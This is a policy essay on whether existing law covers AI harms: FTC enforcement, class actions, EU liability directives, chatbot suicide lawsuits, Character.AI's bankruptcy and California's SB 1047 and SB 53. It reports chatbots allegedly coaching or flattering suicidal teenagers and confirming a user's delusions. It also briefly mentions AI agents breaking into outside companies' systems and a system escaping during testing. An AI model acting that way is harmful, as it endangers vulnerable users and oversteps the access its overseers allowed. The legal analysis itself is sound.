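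State enforcement offers some protection if federal enforcement priorities change. Republican attorneys general brought seven of the eight October suits, while the attorneys general of Arizona and California are Democrats. But federal policy may narrow that protection. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its own ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. Section 5 could then be used to strike down state rules as well as to argue that they are unnecessary.

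### Getting the money back

For decades, the FTC's simplest way to recover money was to ask a federal court for an injunction and an order to repay customers. The commission told Congress that it had returned $11.2 billion to nearly ten million people in this way over five years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had been using authorised only injunctions.

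The FTC can still seek refunds by a longer route. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A start-up that sincerely overrates its AI model can easily meet the definition of deception, but showing that it was dishonest is much harder, so the FTC might stop the advertisement while the company keeps what it earned.

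The FTC can still seek money when a company has broken one of its specific regulations. The sellers of AI-run shops were subject to the Business Opportunity Rule, which allowed the commission to ask a court directly for refunds. A 2024 FTC rule on fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, likewise allows civil penalties for knowing violations. So under the old general ban, the FTC has the most power to obtain money where a more specific rule already exists. Defenders of existing law could propose an easy amendment, since Congress could restore the lost power without mentioning AI.

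Attorneys general have their own powers to seek restitution and penalties, which *AMG* did not touch.

### A million losses of $20

Suppose a company uses a false claim to sell an AI tool for $20 a month, and one million people each pay for one month before cancelling, losing $20 million in total. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone came to C$125, so a customer who sued for $20 would probably spend more than she could win. Judge Richard Posner wrote of a similar problem in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." If no one sued, the company would keep the $20 million.

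A class action combines the claims. If lawyers recovered the full $20 million and took a quarter of it, $15 million would remain, or $15 for each customer. In practice, many settlements pay only people who file a claim, and *Consumers and Class Actions*, a 2019 FTC staff study, found a median claims rate of 9 percent. At that rate, 90,000 people would claim their $20, for a total of $1.8 million. If the company got back the other $18.2 million, before legal fees, the suit would hardly deter it. Paying out the whole fund would preserve the deterrent.

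Many customers never get that far, because they have accepted terms that send disputes to individual arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included one too. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a proposed class action in which the judge refused to force ChatGPT users into arbitration with Microsoft but dismissed their antitrust claim.

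An attorney general is not a party to those terms and can still sue. At $10,000 per violation, Florida or Arkansas would need to prove only 2,000 violations to match the whole $20 million. That would be enough to deter a company that expected to be caught every time. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to reach $200 million, or 20,000 violations, before the scheme stopped being worthwhile on average. Section 5 covers such a case in principle, since the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness treats a small harm to a large number of people as substantial. But the million customers all depend on a few offices choosing their case from among thousands.

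### What the companion-chatbot laws added

Companion chatbots are programs that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Campbell, Bonta and forty other attorneys general could apply existing law to these chatbots. The West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards* describes a letter in which the 42 demanded better protections from the largest AI companies. Legislators in California and New York still passed new statutes in 2025.

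California's Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They may run a chatbot only if they have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to crisis services, and they must publish that procedure. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and remember that the chatbot is not a person, and they must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The statute does not cover ordinary customer-service bots, such as Air Canada's.

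Existing law already covered parts of SB 243. A chatbot that claims to be human deceives its user under any reading of Section 5, and Arizona argues that hiding a chatbot's manipulative features is deceptive too. But if an operator has no plan for suicidal users, an enforcer using the general law must show that the omission misled people or was likely to cause them substantial injury. Under SB 243 the missing plan is itself a violation, and a regulator or journalist can check for it on the operator's website. The fixed damages also make it worth suing over a real injury that is hard to value in money. A plaintiff must still have been injured, however, so the statute would not help the million customers in the example above.

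New York's law, in force since November 2025, adds the missing duty. It has similar requirements on suicide and on reminding users that they are not talking to a human, but enforcement still depends on the attorney general alone.

Defenders can reply that public enforcers and class actions are already filling the gap. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts about 80 suits against OpenAI by states and by private plaintiffs, who mostly allege personal injury. The day before the eight states filed, lawyers proposed a class action over children's data. Attorneys general have also recently used older laws against another large company. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled state claims about harm to young users. Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts the settlement at $16.7 billion, while *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT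 hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts it at $18 billion. Either sum would deter a company at least as much as any plausible fine under SB 243.

The same settlement also shows how long litigation can take. The main group of states sued Meta in 2023, and a user who was thirteen then was about sixteen when the company settled. OpenAI added parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers while lawsuits were accumulating, as a defender of liability would predict. But new statutes were pending or in force over the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether the lawsuits or the statutes prompted the changes.

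The attorneys general who enforce consumer protection law do not argue that their existing powers are enough. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, under both the state's consumer law and a data privacy act that had been in force for eight days, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

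The Cato Institute wants states to keep general laws like Kentucky's and give up those whose primary purpose is to regulate AI, which would probably include SB 243. That trade looks reasonable for false advertising, where the old standard is nearly sufficient. It is harder to defend for suicidal teenagers, because the new duty places little burden on operators and its benefit comes before anyone has grounds to sue. Starting in July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, which will provide better evidence. Attorneys general can now obtain that number only by demanding it from one company at a time.

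## Proof: suing over harm caused by AI

An attorney general can demand a company's records before filing suit, but a person harmed by an AI system usually has to build her case from what she saw happen. The *proof* premise, that somebody can detect a breach and prove it, is therefore most doubtful in private lawsuits. European Union legislators spent three years arguing over whether it holds for AI.

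### What a claimant has to prove

Private claims over harm mostly take two forms. In a *fault-based* claim, such as one for negligence, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a *product liability* claim, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If a defect makes a kettle explode, its maker is liable for the harm even if nobody at the factory did anything wrong.

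Suppose a clinic uses a program to check photographs of moles. The program classes a patient's melanoma as harmless, and she learns about the cancer a year later. The clinic bought the program from a software company, which had adapted a larger company's image model. That model was trained on pictures from several hospitals. To bring a claim based on fault, the patient has to work out which of them owed her a duty. She then has to find a careless act, although the cause may be a gap in the training pictures that nobody noticed. Mindy Duffourc, who teaches private law, points out in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that when opaque medical systems cause harm, it is often unclear whether anyone is at fault. The patient must also show that a more careful company would have produced a program that recognised her melanoma, and that her doctor would have acted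 on the result.

Under product liability, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But a program that is right 95 times in 100 is not obviously defective just because it was wrong about her. To show a flaw in the design, she would need to examine the model and its training data, which belong to the companies she is suing. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's note *AI Liability* adds that long chains of suppliers make causation harder to prove, especially when several AI agents work together. It also says that foreseeable harm is harder to prove when a system is unpredictable.

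In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard a claim by women whose mothers had taken a drug during pregnancy. Some 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them recover from each maker according to its share of the market. That worked because the pills were identical. The clinic, the software company and the hospitals each contributed something different to the melanoma program, and their market shares have no bearing on which of them caused the error.

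### One chance in three

A claim can fail on causation even when everyone agrees that a tool did harm. Suppose a bank's staff wrongly refuse loans to 10 in every 100 applicants who meet its criteria. The bank then carelessly installs a screening tool without testing it, and the tool refuses the 10 whom the staff would have refused, plus five more.

All fifteen sue, and in many countries all fifteen would lose, because each has to show that the breach more likely than not caused her loss. The tool made the difference for five of them, but nobody can say which five, so each claimant has only a one-in-three chance of being among them.

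If *b* is the rate of wrongful refusals before the tool and *t* the rate after it, the chance that the tool caused any one refusal is (*t* − *b*)/*t*. That chance exceeds one half only when the tool more than doubles that rate. If the rate starts at 10 in 100 and rises to 20, the chance is exactly half and the claimants lose, but if it rises to 21, the chance is 11/21, about 52 percent, and all 21 claimants win.

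This gives the bank odd incentives. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants a year, and each wrongful refusal costs someone €1,000 in more expensive credit elsewhere. At 15 in 100, the tool causes 500 extra refusals and €500,000 of loss, and the bank pays nothing. At 21 in 100, the tool causes €1.1 million of loss and the bank pays €2.1 million. If a court awarded every claimant a third of her loss in the 15-in-100 case, the bank would pay €500,000, equal to the harm it caused, but courts rarely award a share of a loss outside special situations like the one in *Sindell*.

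The one-in-three figure assumes that the tool repeats all of the staff's mistakes. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, the staff would have wrongly refused only about one in ten of the people whom the tool wrongly refused. The tool would then be the cause in about 90 percent of cases, and all fifteen claimants should win. The two error rates are consistent with either assumption. To find out which is true, the staff would have to decide the fifteen files again without the tool. The bank holds the files, so access to evidence may matter more to these applicants than any rule about causation.

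Occasionally a claimant can test the software herself. The tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected an applicant, then offered her an interview when she applied again with the same details but a later date of birth. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued in 2022, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and the company settled for $365,000. The test worked because the rule was simple and the applicant guessed it.

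### Europe's two directives

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its national law. One would replace the 1985 product liability rules. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove while leaving the definition of fault to national law.

It had two main provisions. The first allowed a court to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment, to disclose evidence about the system. A claimant could ask for the order before suing, but had to show that the claim was plausible. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

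The second device was a *presumption of causality*. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, unless the defendant rebutted this. The claimant still had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to her damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation.

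The bank's applicants would have gained more from disclosure than from the presumption. The presumption would have spared them from explaining how a lack of testing had led the tool to make errors. But the bank could still have argued that its staff would have refused them anyway, and cited its old error rate as evidence. A disclosure order could have given them the individual files.

The proposal might also have excluded them altogether. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), points to a passage suggesting that it did not cover damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI system had only given advice. If a clerk clicked "refuse" on the tool's recommendation, the directive might not have applied, although Frattone thinks courts could have closed this gap.

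Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that, at a European Parliament hearing in April 2025, the German liberal Svenja Hahn argued against the AI Liability Directive, saying that existing product liability and national tort law sufficed and that consumers had enough ways to claim. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended scrapping the directive for other reasons. She said that member states would have implemented it in different ways, and that she wanted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, fully in place before proposing anything new. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

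Lawyers have defended the older law more fully than the politicians did. Rimkute argues in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* that national courts already have most of what the directive offered. French courts may presume causation when no other plausible cause remains, and German courts may do so when a product makes a harm more likely and that harm then occurs. Judges can also draw adverse inferences against a party that withholds evidence. Rimkute expects EU law to push all national courts in this direction whenever a company breaches the AI Act, because it forbids rules that make an EU right excessively hard to enforce.

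Rimkute's main precedent is *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the EU's Court of Justice let French judges rely on circumstantial evidence that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused a man's illness, although medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out the link. It is a good precedent for flexible proof, but the man and his family sued in 2006, and he died before the court answered eleven years later. The judgment also concerned the product liability directive, and her extension of it to the AI Act is only an argument.

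### The "existing law" had just changed

When Hahn said that product liability law was enough, the EU had two versions of it. The 1985 rules left unclear whether software was a product. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), was six months old, and claimants could not use it until December 2026.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on its own. Suppose an app that controls an insulin pump installs an update and gives its user a dangerous overdose. She sues the app's maker, using the pump's dose history and her hospital records as evidence. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary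 use, or that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if such defects typically cause overdoses.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This will help more in Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

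The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive limits how it can avoid liability. It cannot object that the fault arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. If the defect lay in another company's AI model, the injured person can recover the whole sum from either company. The maker's terms of use cannot limit what it owes her. The maker still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific knowledge at the time. Makers of AI systems whose failures surprise their own engineers are likely to use this defence often.

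None of this helps the bank's applicants, because the directive compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It does not cover money lost without such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money. The article also reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its agent with the client. Companies cannot claim under the directive at all, and it does not cover a system that escapes during testing before anyone has put it on the market or into service. Hugging Face would therefore have had no claim under it over the July 2026 intrusion.

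People with losses outside these limits must prove fault under national law, and the withdrawn AI liability directive was meant to help them do it. The product directive's drafters had counted on that help. A draft from the Council of the EU (2024) referred to the AI liability directive as the source of common rules on disclosure and proof for fault-based claims.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. Some countries will not be ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on its draft law in November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not by itself impose duties on one private party towards another, so until Austria passes the law, a victim there will have to rely on a court reading the old statute generously,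 or sue the state for missing the deadline.

Hahn's version of the claim that existing law is enough was therefore weak. Legislators had just decided that the 1985 rules needed new definitions and easier proof, and nobody had yet tested the replacement in court. The episode is better evidence for amending general law than for leaving it alone. The new directive covers all software, as well as ordinary products such as kettles, so the EU did not need an AI statute to make these changes. But the reasons for easing proof, that the technology is complex and the defendant holds the evidence, apply just as much to a patient who sues her clinic for fault. The EU changed the law for product liability claims but left fault claims to national courts.

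The argument returned in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, and that the Greens' Kim van Sparrentak asked for it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Virkkunen made the same argument about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Hahn had relied on a different existing law. Frattone notes that the AI Act gives individuals little beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a regulator. Someone harmed by an agent cannot use it to claim compensation. Kokalari had also led Parliament's work on a package that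 delayed a core part of the Act.

### American suits over chatbots

American courts have had to adapt older law to chatbots largely on their own. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024, alleging that he had become obsessed with one of its chatbots. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and so cannot be a defective product, and that free-speech protections barred the suit. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims on either ground, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* and Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025).

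*Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that Conway's ruling treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas its chatbots expressed. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A tendency to flatter unhappy teenagers is harder to classify, because the company creates it through training but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that the parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the boy's death. Because the ruling came from a trial judge, it does not bind other courts.

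Causation is central to the suits against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents sued after their 16-year-old son killed himself in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This defence resembles the bank's argument that its staff would have refused the applicants anyway.

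Lawyers seem to have prepared for that defence in a newer case, filed in October 2026 over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups bringing the suit, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This resembles the French method of inferring a cause by ruling out the others. That method favours claimants who were healthy beforehand. A teenager with a history of depression has a harder case on causation, although careful designers should worry most about users like him.

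Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Both estates sued, his in federal court and hers in a California state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state one. He reasoned that the chatbot might have caused the mother's death without causing the son's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. Judges are therefore applying the old legal elements carefully, but this means deciding twice whether the chatbot caused harm.

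A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that the number could soon pass 50 and that the litigation might last for years. Coordination reduces each family's cost of proof because one judge handles the shared questions of evidence. These plaintiffs also have an advantage over the bank's applicants because their conversations were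 saved, so a jury can read what the chatbot wrote without understanding how the model works.

Most American courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In litigation over social media, a California judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims over their design go forward. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. So a claimant who loses the product argument may still have a case, but must prove carelessness, which is harder. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the question by applying product liability law to AI systems nationwide.

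### Hiring software and AB 316

Plaintiffs in American discrimination cases can get around the one-in-three problem by relying on group statistics. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from the company Workday, and all of them rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, although it was not the employer for any of the jobs.

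In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent and so subject to the same law. She thought treating software differently from a human recruiter could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she let his age discrimination claim go forward as a *collective action*, which other applicants aged 40 or over may join. Workday had told the court its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

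Plaintiffs in such a case can show that a tool rejects older applicants at a higher rate without explaining how it reaches any one decision. Courts have also applied a version of the presumption of causality for decades. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once plaintiffs have proved a pattern of deliberate discrimination, the employer must show that a particular applicant would have been rejected anyway. A similar rule would help the bank's fifteen applicants, but they can rely on discrimination law only if the tool's mistakes fall mainly on a protected group, such as one defined by race or age.

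California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute would have ruled out Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. But the Canadian tribunal rejected that argument without any such statute, and American courts would probably have done the same. The main benefit of AB 316 is that it saves people the legal fees of settling the question in court.

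Under AB 316, defendants can still use other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability. The bank could no longer argue that the tool acted autonomously, but it could still argue that its staff would have refused the same people. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case does not depend on autonomy. The statute stops defendants from shifting blame to the machine, but does little to help a claimant who cannot show what the machine did.

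### Leaving it to the judges

Duffourc would rather have national courts adapt the law than have the EU set the rules, because fault depends on local practice and on principles like reasonableness that judges know how to apply. The American cases give her view some support, since within a few years judges have accepted that an app can be defective in design and that a software vendor can be liable for discriminatory hiring. A judge's mistake affects one case and can be corrected on appeal, whereas a bad directive would bind 27 countries until they agreed to amend it.

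The law has also adapted unevenly. Frattone contrasts two European decisions on access to algorithms. Germany's highest civil court held in 2014 that a credit-scoring company could keep its formula secret, while a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 against a Dutch government system for predicting welfare fraud. The rulings differ partly because one defendant was a private company and the other a government, but a borrower still has little idea how much of a scoring formula she could see. In the United States, Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. If those courts disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, a family's rights will depend on which state it lives in.

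Settlements slow the process further, since judges can only develop the law in cases that reach them. Garcia's settlement may have been the best result for her, but the next family must still argue causation from the beginning. Some defendants may also have too little money to pay a claimant who proves her case.

Letting courts adapt the law case by case works best for the people suing OpenAI, who have suffered terrible losses, kept the transcripts and found lawyers willing to wait years for payment. The applicant wrongly refused by a bank has lost €1,000 and may not know that a tool was involved. She is unlikely to bring a case that would let a judge improve the law for her. A right to see her own file, or a rule that claimants be paid in proportion to the chance that the tool harmed them, would have to come from a legislature.

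## Harm too large to pay for or undo: the limits of liability

A family that wins its case against an AI company can collect damages only if the company has the money to pay them. Deterrence has a similar limit, because a company that would be bankrupted by one judgment has no added reason to fear a larger one. This was not a problem in Jake Moffatt's case, since an airline can easily pay C$812. It matters when a small company's product kills people, or when any company's product could kill thousands.

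### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that should decide when a society makes people pay for accidents and when it regulates their behavior beforehand.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A factory owner usually understands the factory better than an official does, so the official may require useless precautions and overlook cheap ones. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the owner. But a regulator can know more than the owner if it collects reports from a whole industry and sees a pattern that no single firm has had enough accidents to notice.

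Another is whether the injurer could pay for all the harm. Lawyers describe a defendant who could not pay as *judgment-proof*. Shavell also asked whether the injurer might escape suit because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. The million customers who each lost $20 and the bank's fifteen applicants had this problem. The last is administrative cost, which is usually lower for courts because they deal only with accidents that have happened.

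Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability, but injurers who cannot pay or will never be sued are a reason to regulate. Shavell thought that societies mostly choose sensibly between the two on these grounds, leaving the typical tort to the courts and directly constraining activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither method alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers never pay in full. He concluded that using both is generally better.

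Shavell's analysis supports relying on existing liability law for most of what AI products do wrong, such as misquoting a refund policy. It gives much less support when the possible harm far exceeds what the company could pay.

### A $10 billion accident at a $1 billion company

Let *p* be the chance of an accident in a given year and *L* the loss it would cause. Society's expected loss is *pL*. If the company has assets *A*, and the chance that a court will hold it liable is *q*, the company's own expected loss is

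*pq* · min(*L*, *A*)

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose an AI company with $1 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a court would certainly hold it liable. Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, but the company's is only $1 million because it can lose no more than its assets. A safety measure that costs $3 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year for society but only $500,000 for the company, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

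Even if the company could never escape liability, it would need $6 billion in assets before the measure paid for itself. If it had an even chance of escaping, the measure would save it at most $2.5 million, too little to justify the purchase however rich the company was. Difficulties of proof therefore weaken the incentives of rich companies too.

A $1 billion company also has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. A measure that cut the loss from $10 billion to $2 billion would save society an average of $8 million a year but save the company nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it.

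The formula leaves out several things that make companies more careful than it implies. Managers do not want to kill anyone, and customers leave companies whose products kill people. Bankruptcy also destroys the value of future profits, so for a fast-growing developer *A* should be much larger than the money it has in the bank. Google could pay for a $10 billion accident. So for most accidents that the largest developers might cause, ability to pay is not the weak point of existing law.

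Some harms are too large for any AI developer to pay for. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, roughly two-fifths of what the United States produces in a year. If someone used an AI model to help start one, the developer could pay only a small part of the damage. Liability can deter companies from causing deaths even though money can't undo them, because the threat of damages influences what companies do beforehand. But deterrence fails here because a company can't lose more than it has, which is far less than the harm.

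### Character.AI's creditors

The problem has already come up on a small scale. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 after "a wave of claims" about harm to teenagers (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

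Character.AI's operating problems were probably its worst. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a blog post that draws on court filings and press reports, puts the company's spending on computing at $10 million a month in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company might well have failed even if nobody had sued it, so the case is poor evidence that liability destroys AI start-ups. It better illustrates how a company can be short of money for unrelated reasons when its victims seek compensation.

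Megan Garcia, whose suit over her son's death produced the ruling that a chatbot app can be a product, was in a better position than later claimants may be. Character.AI agreed to settle with her in January 2026, in a deal that also covered Google and Character.AI's two founders (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The same defendants settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit at once but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, dates the final settlement and dismissal to October, the month of the bankruptcy.

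Google could pay whatever Character.AI could not. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google also licensed the start-up's technology in 2024, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. Much of that money went to investors, so a large sum had already left the company when Garcia sued that October. Families who sue a start-up without such a partner will be able to collect only from the start-up.

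People who have not settled with Character.AI are now its creditors. A bankruptcy filing halts private lawsuits against the company, and the law puts secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy ahead of ordinary injury claims. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has bid $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the app and the continuing business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Ten awards of $5 million would use up the combined $44.7 million in cash even if the company owed nothing to anyone else. Claimants may recover more if they can connect Google to the harm or if the company's insurers contribute.

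Claimants probably cannot pursue the app's new owner. The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). An earlier contract with the same buyer, at a lower price, required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Bankruptcy courts have good reason to approve such terms, because a buyer who took on the old claims would pay less, leaving less for creditors. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

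If Shannon approves the sale, the app will continue under an owner that owes the earlier victims nothing. Rijo notes that the November contract did not commit the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale. However, the company writes in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will maintain its standards and that no accounts of under-18s will transfer. California's companion-chatbot statute is more dependable because it requires whoever operates the chatbot to have a procedure for suicidal users, even after a change of owner.

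### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature tried to deal with much larger harms in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would also have let the attorney general sue before anyone was hurt.

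Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but unlike Youngkin in Virginia, he did not argue that existing law was enough. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using the model in a risky setting. His objection matches Shavell's point about knowledge, that officials may regulate the wrong thing.

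Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, replied to the group's first draft on behalf of individual staff at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. They defended computing-power thresholds as the best first filter available, but expected any fixed number to go out of date, and noted that the final text of SB 1047 had almost no means of updating its thresholds.

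In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the risks they find in models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require outside audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

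The fines are small. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. In the example above, a $1 million fine that was sure to be imposed would raise the company's benefit from the safety measure to $1.5 million, half of what the measure costs. New York's $3 million fine would be enough, but only against a repeat offender that was sure to be caught. A company can also avoid a violation by leaving an expensive measure out of its published plan, since the law mostly requires it to follow that plan.

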